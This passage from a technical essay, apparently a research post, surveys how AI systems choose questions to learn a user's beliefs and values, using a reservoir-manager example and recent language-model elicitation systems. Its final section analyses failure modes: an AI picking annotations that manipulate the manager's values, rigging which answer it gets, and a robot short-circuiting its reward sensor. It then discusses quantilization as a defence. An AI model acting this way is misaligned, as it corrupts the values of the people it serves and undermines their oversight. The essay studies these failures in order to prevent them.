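If the question about p has a probability u of being ugly, asking it has an expected value of (1 − u) × 0.775. This is higher than the 0.75 from holding straight away only if u is below about 3.2 percent. Asking whether HOLD is better than RELEASE is more valuable, so the AI could accept a probability of up to 6.25 percent that this question is ugly.

After hearing that p is 0.4, the AI can ask for r as a follow-up, which raises its expected reward from 0.65 to 0.70 and justifies a risk of up to 7.1 percent. If every question carries the same risk, having the option to ask a follow-up raises the highest acceptable risk for the first question from 3.2 to 4.4 percent.

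A bad question does less damage. If the manager fails to answer the question about p with probability b, and this has nothing to do with p or r, the gain from asking is

0.025 × (1 − b) − 0.775 × u.

When the chance of no answer, b, is 40 percent and there is no risk of an ugly question, the gain from asking falls from 0.025 to 0.015. The acceptable risk of an ugly question also falls, from 3.2 to 1.9 percent. If asking takes up manager time worth 0.01, even a question with no risk of being ugly isn't worthwhile once b exceeds 60 percent.

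These thresholds depend heavily on how bad the result of an ugly question could be. In the reservoir example, a flood has a utility of 0. If an ugly question could lead to something much worse, with a utility of −9, the highest acceptable risk for the question about p would fall from 3.2 percent to about 0.26 percent.

The AI also has to know these risks before it asks. In Kosoy's game, it can learn from a bad question by trying another annotation, but it can't ask any more questions after an ugly one. Its knowledge of which questions are harmful therefore has to come from its prior or from the answers to safe questions.

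### Looking more than one question ahead

An AI that always asks the single most valuable question can miss a useful pair of questions. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012), a paper on product recommendations, notes that two questions may be valuable together even if neither has any value alone.

This can happen at the reservoir. Suppose p is either 0.1 or 0.3, and r is either 0.5 or 0.75, with all four combinations equally likely. Without asking, the AI holds and expects 0.8. If it learns only that p is 0.3, holding is worth 0.7 and releasing 0.625, so it still holds. If it learns only that r is 0.75, holding is still worth 0.8, so it holds again. No answer to either question alone would change its action, so each question has a value of zero. But if it asks both and learns that p is 0.3 and r is 0.75, it releases and gains 0.05. That happens a quarter of the time, so the pair is worth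 0.0125, which an AI that looks only one question ahead would miss.

The remedy is to plan whole sequences of questions. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes the ideal plan as one that balances the burden of answering against the better decisions that might follow. It says this plan is very difficult to compute, and instead chooses each question by looking only one step ahead.

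*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) gives guarantees for a related problem, in which the AI keeps asking until it knows what to do. The paper groups hypotheses into decision regions, each containing the hypotheses for which a particular decision is good enough. The AI can stop once all the remaining hypotheses fall into one region. In the four-manager example, the HOLD region contains three managers and the RELEASE region contains one. Asking for p, and then for r only if necessary, reaches a single region after 1.5 questions on average, while identifying the exact manager with these questions takes two.

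If every region contains one hypothesis, generalised binary search works fairly well. It chooses the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. On average, it needs at most roughly log *n* times the minimum number of questions, where *n* is the number of hypotheses. For larger regions, *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) proves a bound that also depends on how many hypotheses a region contains and how many regions overlap.

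These results come close to Kosoy's game if every query is known to be good. They don't cover annotations or ugly questions, and they require the AI to keep asking until the decision is settled, even when another question could hardly improve it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) does allow for irreversible mistakes. Its agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. But the danger comes from the agent's actions, and asking is always safe.

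### Choosing without a prior

All these calculations need a prior, but the AI may have no good reason to consider one value of r more likely than another. It can then use ranges of possible values instead. The maximum regret of an action is the most the AI could lose, across all values of r still possible, by taking it instead of the best action. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret among the available actions.

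Suppose the AI knows that the worried manager gives the storm a probability of 0.4, so HOLD is worth 0.6, but knows only that r is between 0 and 1. It asks yes-or-no questions of the form "Is r at least b?", halving the range each time. The manager, whose r is 0.5, answers truthfully:

| Latest answer | Range for r | Maximum regret of HOLD | Maximum regret of RELEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
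| At least 0.5: yes | 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| At least 0.75: no | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| At least 0.625: no | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

After three answers, the AI can hold, knowing that it will lose at most 0.025.

A more cautious rule, called maximin, chooses the action with the best worst case. Under maximin, the AI would hold after the first "yes", because holding is certain to be worth 0.6 while releasing might be worth only 0.5. Under minimax regret, it would release, because holding could be 0.4 worse than releasing, while releasing could be at most 0.1 worse than holding. Releasing is the wrong choice for this manager, but the AI loses no more than the 0.1 it was prepared to lose.

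*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to sequences of decisions. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. The system is given these probabilities but only a range for the reward of each action in each state. It finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, then asks a question like those in the table about one of the rewards.

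They compare two ways of choosing that reward. One picks the reward with the widest range. The other also considers how often the reward would matter, so it gives more weight to actions taken often by the AI's current policy or by the policy it might most regret not choosing.

On 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the weighted method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, but needed more answers to prove it. The combined width of the ranges was still 67.8 percent of its starting value. Asking about the widest range reduced this to 15.6 percent, but regret fell more slowly. The weighted method asked up to eight questions about a few important rewards and none about most of the others.

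Regan and Boutilier also tried a problem with 900 combinations of states and actions, in which an AI divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the system asked about only 12 percent of the combinations. With maximin policies, the same way of choosing questions led it to ask about 68 percent of them.

The simulated users in these experiments always answered correctly, and the guarantee depends on that. Suppose the worried manager misjudges gambles as Tversky and Kahneman's formula predicts, and answers as if r were about 0.65. The answers would be yes, no and yes, and the AI would conclude that r is between 0.625 and 0.75. It would calculate a maximum regret of zero and release, but the manager's true regret would be 0.1. A wrong answer removes the true value from the range, and later questions can't restore it.

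One compromise is to keep probabilities but choose cautiously. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) calculates the expected loss from choosing each option over each alternative, then recommends the option whose largest expected loss is smallest. If the AI needs to know more, it asks the user to compare this option with the alternative that gives it the largest expected loss. If the AI's model allows for mistaken answers, a mistake shifts the probabilities but need not rule out the user's true preferences.

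### Asking easy questions

Choosing questions that split the possibilities evenly can produce ones that nobody can answer, such as which digit a blur between a 5 and a 7 shows. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that asks whether a person would like it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

Bıyık and colleagues identify a problem with a popular method called volume removal, which favours questions whose answers the robot expects to split evenly. The method doesn't distinguish between an even split that arises because different people would give different answers and one that arises because everybody would guess. They prove that showing a person two identical options is a perfect question by the method's standard.

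A question's information gain is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

Suppose the AI at the reservoir considers r = 0.5 and r = 0.8 equally likely and can ask the manager one of two yes-or-no questions. For each question, the correct answer is yes under one value of r and no under the other. The manager would answer the easy question correctly 90 percent of the time and the hard one 60 percent of the time. Volume removal scores the questions equally because the AI considers both answers to each equally likely. But the easy question gives 0.53 bits of information about r, and the hard one gives only 0.03.

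Bıyık and colleagues tested this with people. Fifteen answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws an object into a basket, and another 12 answered questions about a real robot arm reaching for something. Each participant got 30 questions, 15 chosen by each method, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also found fewer pairs of options indistinguishable and preferred the behaviour that the system had learned from the information-gain questions. All these differences were statistically significant, though the groups were small. Before they started, participants ranked the relevant features, which were described in plain language. This was meant to make their answers more consistent, so people who hadn't thought about their preferences beforehand might have found the questions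 harder.

In simulations, an "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers. It also helped the system learn, because that answer also gives information about a person's preferences. Bıyık and colleagues tried penalising questions in which the options differed in several ways, since people might find it easier to compare options that differ mainly in one respect. For an interface like Kosoy's, the penalty could also depend on the length of an annotation.

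Once each question carries a penalty, the system also needs to know when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues propose stopping when no question's information exceeds its penalty, and they prove that this is optimal. But their proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance. When follow-up questions can depend on earlier answers, a first question can be worth asking even if it wouldn't be worthwhile alone.

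For example, suppose the AI is 90 percent sure that the manager has an ordinary view of floods, and divides the other 10 percent equally among eight unusual views. The best yes-or-no question is whether the manager has the ordinary view, which gives 0.47 bits on average. If a question must give at least 0.5 bits to be worth asking, an AI that follows the rule will ask nothing, and will never find out if the manager's view is unusual. But one time in ten the answer would be "no", and three more questions, each giving a full bit, would then identify the unusual view. On average, this plan takes 1.3 questions and gives 0.77 bits, which is more than the 0.65 bits needed to make that many questions worth asking.

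### Wrong models and expensive searches

Predicting which questions a person can answer requires a model of that person. Bıyık and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of noisy choice and say that its accuracy is the main limit of their approach. They suggest learning a separate model for each user.

If an AI's model of a person is wrong, asking can be worse than not asking. In the example of the four managers, if the manager is asked for p and gives the wrong one of the two values with probability e, an AI that always trusts the answer expects 0.775 but gets 0.775 − 0.15e on average. When e is above one in six, this is less than the 0.75 it would get by holding without asking. An AI that knew the error rate would avoid the loss by ignoring the answer. So information is guaranteed not to hurt the AI's decisions only if it has a good idea of how reliable the answers are.

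Finding a good question can also take too much computation. Vendrov and colleagues point out that a shop with N items has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs to ask about. For a million items, that is about 500 billion pairs, and scoring each pair involves checking every item for each possible answer.

Viappiani and Boutilier found a shortcut in 2010. The system starts with any pair of items and works out what it would recommend after each possible answer. Those two recommendations become the new pair, and the system repeats this until the pair stops changing. If people always answer correctly, the new question is never less useful than the old one. Vendrov and colleagues instead let the system invent items with any combination of attributes, improve the invented pair in small steps, and replace each invented item with the most similar real one. They also use this method for questions that mention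 only a few attributes, which should be easier for people to answer.

Neither shortcut transfers easily to F. Changing a product's price slightly usually changes its appeal slightly, but changing one symbol in a formula can reverse its meaning, so small steps don't reliably lead to better questions. And if the AI's possible recommendations are complete policies for a reservoir, the manager probably can't answer when asked to compare two of them.

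The AI could instead generate a limited number of questions and score only those. Bıyık and colleagues chose from 500,000 randomly generated questions in their simulations. Random formulas in F would mostly be irrelevant to the reservoir, so the AI would need a generator that favored questions worth asking. Language models are an obvious candidate, and *Alignment between human and agent* discusses how to approximate the value of information for the questions they generate.

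## Language models that question their users

Language models can write sensible questions about almost anything, and researchers have built several systems in which a model asks a person questions about what they want. None of the systems below uses a formal language as expressive as F, but together they include working versions of several parts of Kosoy's interface.

### Early systems

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) simply told GPT-4 to ask informative questions. They called this generative active task elicitation and tested it with 388 people. Each person spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked some people open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented borderline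 cases for a third group to judge. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then read what each person had written and predicted that person's answers to new questions.

Predictions were better in 6 of 10 comparisons when GPT-4 had asked people questions than when they had written a paragraph. Yes-or-no questions beat paragraphs on all three subjects, although the study had too few participants to confirm this for the one about stolen bread. One participant's paragraph shows why questions can help. The participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

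The study asked real people about their tastes and moral values, but not about how likely they thought things were. Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed what people wanted. The people it questioned answered the test questions much like those who had written paragraphs instead, which suggests that the five-minute conversation had little effect on what they wanted.

STaR-GATE (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask questions instead of relying on instructions. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), the method simulated conversations and selected the ones that made a reference answer most likely. The model then learned from the selected conversations.

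In both approaches, the text of the conversation is the only record of what the AI has learned about the user. The AI has no explicit list of hypotheses, so nobody can calculate how much a question should reduce its uncertainty.

### OPEN: formal questions in plain words

A system called OPEN comes closer to Dialogic RL, because each of its questions has both a formal version and a plain-language version. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tested it on news recommendations in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. GPT-4 first lists ten features of an article that might matter to a reader, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by importance. OPEN then represents the reader by one weight for each feature. All the weights start out uncertain, especially those for the features GPT-4 ranked highest.

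A formal question is a choice between two imaginary articles, A and B, each with two of the ten features. The probability that the reader chooses A is

σ(θ · φ(A) − θ · φ(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here φ(A) lists the features of A, θ lists the reader's weights, and the dot product adds up the weights of the features that are present. OPEN finds the pair of articles with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an English question with an example of each kind of article. After the reader chooses, OPEN updates its probabilities for the weights using an approximate version of Bayes' rule.

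The same method could help the reservoir AI find out whether the manager cares more about crops or electricity. Suppose the AI considers two kinds of manager equally likely. The first gives crops a weight of 2 and electricity a weight of 0, and the second does the reverse. When choosing between a plan that protects crops and one that generates electricity, the first kind picks crops with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. If the manager picks crops, the AI becomes 88 percent sure that the manager is the first kind.

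Now suppose GPT-4 words the question badly and makes the crop plan sound cheaper, so both kinds of manager would pick it. The choice then gives no information about the weights. But the AI's confidence still rises to 88 percent, because it updates on the formal question rather than the one the manager read. The faulty annotation of the flood question caused the same kind of error. OPEN has no step for checking the wording.

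Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each method they compared. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's explicit model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers. The pairs that OPEN selected for its questions were also more useful than those GPT-4 selected alone. A third comparison group received the formal questions as raw lists of features, without GPT-4's wording. Handa and colleagues report that OPEN did better than existing methods that use only a language model or only the mathematics of experimental design. The study tested only participants' taste in news.

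### BED-LLM: hypotheses written in English

OPEN can't learn about anything that GPT-4 leaves off its list of ten features. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by letting a hypothesis be any piece of text, such as a celebrity's name or a paragraph about somebody's taste in films. In each round, a language model writes a varied batch of hypotheses and discards those that conflict with earlier answers. It then proposes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how likely each answer is under each hypothesis.

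These estimates are enough to calculate the expected information gain. For a question x and N hypotheses θ₁ to θ_N, it is approximately

H[(1/N) Σ p(y | θₙ, x)] − (1/N) Σ H[p(y | θₙ, x)],

where y is the answer and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues scored their robot's questions in the same way.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 Questions. The system already knows that the mystery person is a man born in the 20th century, and considers what to ask next:

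| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Like volume removal, several earlier systems selected questions only by how unpredictable the answer was, so they could waste a turn on the question about heavy metal.

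In the experiments, one language model asked the questions and another copy of it, or a different model, answered them. With BED-LLM, the models' success rate was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than when they were simply told to ask informative questions. GPT-4o's success rate, for example, rose from 45 to 93 percent for animals and from 45 to 86 percent for celebrities. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better without BED-LLM.

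BED-LLM works because it doesn't rely on the language model's own reasoning about what it has learned. GPT-4o's success rate for animals was only 25 percent when it didn't discard hypotheses that conflicted with earlier answers. It reached 70 percent when it chose among the same candidate questions by its own judgement.

A deeper problem is that a language model's probabilities don't form one coherent set of beliefs. The probability that the mystery person is Elvis and the answer is "no" shouldn't depend on which of the two is considered first, but a language model generally gives different probabilities when it chooses the person first than when it chooses the answer first. BED-LLM chooses the person first. With the opposite order, GPT-4o's success rate for celebrities fell from 86 to 55 percent. A language model therefore can't directly serve as the prior in Dialogic RL.

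BED-LLM's updates are also cruder than Bayes' rule, since every hypothesis that survives the check counts as equally likely. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the user gives three answers that each have a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. Bayes' rule would make the first hypothesis 27 times as likely as the second. BED-LLM would either treat the two as equally likely or discard the second, depending on its cut-off.

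Twenty Questions tests whether a model can learn facts about a hidden object, not a user's beliefs. Choudhury and colleagues also tried to learn people's tastes in films. A language model played 200 invented viewers, answering five multiple-choice questions as each one and rating the recommendations. Simple prompting was more competitive in this test, but BED-LLM's recommendations still got higher ratings.

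### Pep: learning from other people's preferences

A system can ask fewer questions if it knows which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who ask an AI assistant what to do about a headache. One is a marathon runner who wants fast relief before a race. The other is pregnant and doesn't know that she should avoid ibuprofen, so she doesn't mention her pregnancy and the assistant has to ask. In the paper's experiments, each task involves 20 to 30 possible preferences, a typical user cares about two to four of them, and the assistant can ask only five questions.

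Their system, Pep, first studies complete lists of other users' preferences and learns how these are correlated. In one version, it sorts people into types. When a new user gives an answer, Pep updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule:

P(type | answer) ∝ P(answer | type) × P(type).

For example, suppose half of users are casual and half are formal. Among casual users, 90 percent want a conversational tone and 80 percent want jokes. Among formal users, 10 percent want a conversational tone and 20 percent want jokes. If a new user asks for a conversational tone, Pep raises the probability that they are casual from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that they want jokes then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, although Pep never asked about jokes.

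The version in the main experiments replaces the types with a regression that predicts each preference from the answers so far. It chooses the next question by information gain or by picking the preference with the least certain prediction, whichever works better for the subject.

The headline result is that Pep achieved 80.8 percent alignment with users' stated preferences, compared with 68.5 percent for a language model that had learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning. On this scale, 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response from a model that has the user's complete list of preferences. The results for each subject, with averages calculated from them, give a fuller picture:

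| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| No questions, average user's preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Pep | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

An assistant that asked nothing and assumed everyone was average did better than reinforcement learning on three of the four subjects. Against this baseline, Pep's five questions added about 5 points, not 12. Pep did about as well with six random questions as with five chosen ones, so most of the benefit came from using the correlations rather than from choosing the questions carefully.

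Bose and colleagues say in summary that Pep needs 3 to 5 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning, but their detailed results range from 2.5 times fewer in mathematics to more than 15 times fewer in social reasoning and common sense. Reinforcement learning needed more interactions partly because it tended to produce a fixed list of questions. In mathematics, every user got the same questions, whatever they answered.

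A language model played the users in these experiments, and another judged the responses. The preferences were mostly about presentation, such as an answer's tone and level of detail. To use Pep at the reservoir, the AI would need complete lists of preferences from many other managers. It would also tend to misjudge a manager with an unusual combination of values, unless one of its few questions happened to reveal that combination.

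### Training a model to ask better questions

Other researchers train the language model itself. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to ask for missing details when booking restaurants, hotels and trains. They rewarded it for using the right format and for asking questions that a judge, usually the larger model Claude Sonnet 4, rated as relevant, clear and specific. The model's success rate rose from 25.6 to 46.2 percent, and its conversations became shorter. A simpler training method, which contrasted successful conversations with failed ones that lacked clarifying questions, reached 45.7 percent.

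Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the training conversations and simulated the users in the test, and both training and testing drew on the same part of a public dataset. This makes it hard to know how well the skill would carry over to real customers. A more basic weakness is that the reward depends on the judge's rating of a question, not on whether the answer turns out to be useful. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions.

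Pranav M R and colleagues instead reward a model for what it learns from the answers. They take a detailed description of a photograph, hide up to 15 of the details and rewrite the rest as a short request for an image. A simulated user has the full description but reveals only what the model asks about. The reward is the share of hidden details that appear in the model's final description. If the model uses the answers well, maximising this reward approximately maximises the value of information of the whole conversation.

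The trained model recovered 78 percent of the hidden details when simulated users answered every question, while the untrained model recovered 28 percent after the same number of questions. Without questions, both recovered about 14 percent, so the improvement came from the questions, not better guessing.

They then tested both models with 76 people, who each looked at photographs and tried to get the AI to recreate them. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per photograph with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one. The trained model's descriptions still improved more over people's initial requests, by 0.035 on a similarity score, compared with 0.018 for the untrained model. Its questions were longer and prompted longer answers, but people finished sooner.

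This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people useful questions. But the people had the right answer in front of them throughout, whereas the reservoir manager can't look up how bad a flood would be compared with an early release.

### The problem of simulated users

Training a model to ask questions can take a huge number of conversations, so researchers have a strong reason to simulate the users. But a simulated user is much easier to question than a person. In the Pep experiments, the language model that played the user received a list of preferences and instructions to be consistent and not invent any others. Real people may form their preferences as they answer, but researchers can't use a simulated user with a fixed list to test whether a question reveals a preference or creates it.

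Simulation can also hide misunderstandings. If copies of the same model ask and answer the questions, they will probably use words like "likely" and "safe" in much the same way. Choudhury and colleagues partly addressed this by pairing different models, and BED-LLM kept its advantage. But two models trained on similar text may still interpret each other's answers more accurately than either would interpret a reservoir manager's.

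Simulated users may be least reliable on moral questions, where an alignment researcher would most want to use them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with various backgrounds and compared its answers with those of real participants. It imitated people well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread. Newer models may simulate moral views better, but success in simulating film preferences isn't much evidence of that.

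Real people also stop answering for different reasons than simulated users do. The impatient users that Pranav M R and colleagues simulated stopped at a random point, however good the questions were. In simulations where the models could decide how long to continue, the trained model asked more questions than the untrained one. When real people decided when to stop, the trained model got fewer answers than the untrained one. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and that future simulations should include this.

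### What is missing compared with Dialogic RL

The three systems with an explicit model of the user can be compared with Kosoy's proposal part by part:

| | Dialogic RL | OPEN | BED-LLM | Pep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis about the user | A description of their beliefs and values | A list of ten weights | A piece of text | A type, or a set of predicted preferences |
| The exact form of a question | A formula in F | Two lists of features | None | An item from a fixed list |
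| What the user reads | The formula and its annotation | GPT-4's wording, with examples | A multiple-choice question | A question about the item |
| The effect of an answer | Narrows down the user's beliefs and values | Changes the probabilities of the weights | Discards conflicting hypotheses | Changes the predictions for every item |

None of these systems separates what users want from what they believe about the world. The distinction matters less for news and films than for decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a language model asks each reservoir manager, "Do you prefer to play it safe?" The calm manager might say yes because releasing water is almost as good as a full reservoir. The worried manager might say yes because a storm seems likely. The question is easy to answer, but it doesn't distinguish the two managers, who should do different things after a warning.

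A language model could also ask about the gamble with a 65 percent chance of a full reservoir, which does distinguish them if they judge chances accurately. So English can express precise questions, but a system like BED-LLM has no definition of what an answer implies. It relies on a language model's estimate of how a person who fits some description would respond, and rewording the question could change that estimate. One could prove that the system does well if these estimates are right, but no formula defines what "right" means for a hypothesis such as "a cautious manager who cares about farmers".

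Dialogic RL also depends on English, since the manager relies on the annotation to understand the formula. Its advantage is that the hypotheses, the questions and the consequences of each answer all have exact meanings, so the possible mismatch is between the formula and what the manager understood. With BED-LLM, a mismatch could also arise in the hypotheses, the questions or the consequences.

OPEN shows that a language model can put formal questions into words well enough for real people to answer them usefully. But its formal language is tiny. Each article is described by two features out of ten, which gives 45 kinds of article and only 990 pairs to ask about. OPEN can therefore score every possible question, which no system could do in F.

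## Questions that mislead or harm the user

OPEN's questions about news articles could hardly harm a reader, but an AI that searches F and writes its own annotations can choose from far more questions. The AI can predict what an answer will reveal and how the question will affect the manager.

Suppose the AI scores each question by the reward it expects after hearing the answer, measured by the values the manager then reports. The worried manager gives the storm a probability of 0.4 and values releasing at 0.5, so an honest question can't lead to an expected reward above 0.6, the value of holding. But suppose one question's annotation praises early releases so skilfully that the manager comes to value releasing at 0.95. That question scores 0.95, and the AI releases the water, which is worth only 0.5 by the manager's original values. An AI that looked at ten questions would probably never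 find this one, but an AI that looked at ten billion might, and it would rank the question first.

This question manipulates the manager. Two other failures are possible, and each of the three needs a different remedy. An AI can get a convenient answer without changing the manager, by choosing whom to ask or how to ask them. An answer can also be wrong before it reaches the AI, even if the question is harmless, for instance because somebody showed the manager a forged forecast.

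### Choosing a convenient answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that learn a goal while already pursuing it. In one example, a child asks a parent which career to choose and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, while becoming a doctor is harder and earns 1 if medicine is the goal. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

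In an unriggable process, the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. Let P(h | π) be the probability of a complete history h of actions and observations under policy π, and let R(h) be the average reward function that the agent would hold after h. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the sum

Σ P(h | π) R(h)

is the same for every policy π. A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world. The agent's actions can then reveal the reward function but can't alter it.

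| What the child expects | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable, but the child can influence it |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If separate coin tosses determine the parents' answers, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career. But if the parents disagree, the right career isn't settled until the child chooses which parent to ask.

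Armstrong and colleagues simulated this on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as the correct one. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still went to ask her before collecting the banker's reward, so it earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided them. Under its rules, both careers were equally likely to be right until it asked, so it went for the banker's reward. It expected 4.9 but got −0.1 under the correct reward function.

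The reservoir AI could rig its questions in a similar way, without anyone lying or the manager changing. Suppose one way of asking the calm manager about releasing gives an r of 0.7 and another gives 0.85, and the AI can predict both answers. After the warning, holding is worth 0.818. If the AI takes whichever answer it gets as the truth, it will ask in the second way, because it can then score 0.85 by releasing.

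An AI that treats both answers as evidence about one fixed r has no reason to do this. An answer it could predict with certainty wouldn't change its estimate. If it can't predict the answer, its estimate after asking will, on average, equal its estimate before. Dialogic RL is meant to treat answers this way, since the AI infers a knowledge state that the user already has. But the protection fails if one part of the system predicts how wording affects answers while another part ignores that effect when it updates on them. OPEN's updates ignore the wording, for example, although nothing in OPEN chooses the wording to exploit this.

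Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. If someone tells an AI to maximise whatever reward a person will write in an envelope an hour from now, the AI can write the reward itself. If the AI is instead told to maximise the reward the person would have written had nobody turned the AI on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. At the reservoir, the target could be the value of r that the manager would have given an independent interviewer if the AI had never asked.

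The drawback is that the AI would also ignore whatever the manager learned by talking to it. Deciding which changes of mind an AI should respect is a separate problem. Someone would also have to define "asking" and "the manager" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs can be rigged, so the designers would have to get a lot right in advance.

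### Answers that arrive corrupted

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose information about rewards may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The paper models such errors with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes.

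If any corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in every world. Every world has a mirror world in which the true rewards are reversed (0.8 becomes 0.2) and the corruption hides the difference. The agent observes the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way, so the more reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any policy could have.

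The agent can do better if it learns about a situation from outside it. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really so valuable. If at most *k* situations corrupt the agent's information, reports from more than 2*k* situations are enough, because the correct reports agree and form a majority. For example, the reservoir AI could ask the manager for r on the control-room screen, by telephone and at a meeting in another town. If at most one of these is corrupt and the manager's answer is otherwise stable, the answer that comes up at least twice is the right one.

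Watching a person act is less reliable. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent learns mostly about states it can soon reach, so a faulty sensor in one place can mislead it about that place. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such agents probably can't fully solve the problem.

Asking the manager the same thing in several places exposes a forged message on one screen, but it doesn't expose manipulation, because a manager who has been manipulated by a question will give the same altered answer everywhere. The AI has to avoid asking such a question.

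### Quantilization

Kosoy's main protection against manipulative questions is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as choosing a random action from the top few percent of some distribution.

For questions, the method starts with a trusted distribution γ, which gives each question x a probability γ(x). The AI ranks the questions by how useful it expects them to be. It then goes down the ranking until the probabilities of the questions it has passed add up to a chosen fraction q. (If the last question would take the total past q, the AI counts only part of its probability.) These questions form the top set T. The AI samples one with probability

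Q(x) = γ(x) / q if x is in T, and Q(x) = 0 otherwise.

Let H be the set of harmful questions, and let e be its total probability under γ. At worst, every harmful question is also in the top set. So the probability of asking a harmful question is

Q(H) = γ(H ∩ T) / q ≤ γ(H) / q = e / q.

Suppose that one in a million questions from the trusted distribution is harmful and the AI samples from the top-scoring 1 percent. The chance that any one question it asks is harmful is then at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 questions, the chance of at least one harmful question is at most 10 percent, as long as the one-in-a-million figure holds whatever the AI has already asked. An AI that always picked the top-scoring question would have no such limit, because it would ask a harmful question every time one scored highest.

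| Fraction q | Highest risk per question | Highest risk over 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | No useful limit |

Whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be. In the example with four possible managers, asking for p improved the AI's expected reward by 0.025. This gain is worth the risk unless asking a harmful question would be more than 250 times as bad as having a flood instead of a full reservoir. Permanently damaging the judgement of the person who controls a powerful AI might well be that bad.

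The same argument covers harms of different sizes. MIRI reports that if harm is never negative, the expected harm under quantilization is at most 1/q times that under the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* explains why no other rule offers a better trade-off. If a rule makes any question more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does, the harm could be concentrated on that question and exceed this bound. Among rules that stay within the bound, quantilization has the highest expected usefulness.

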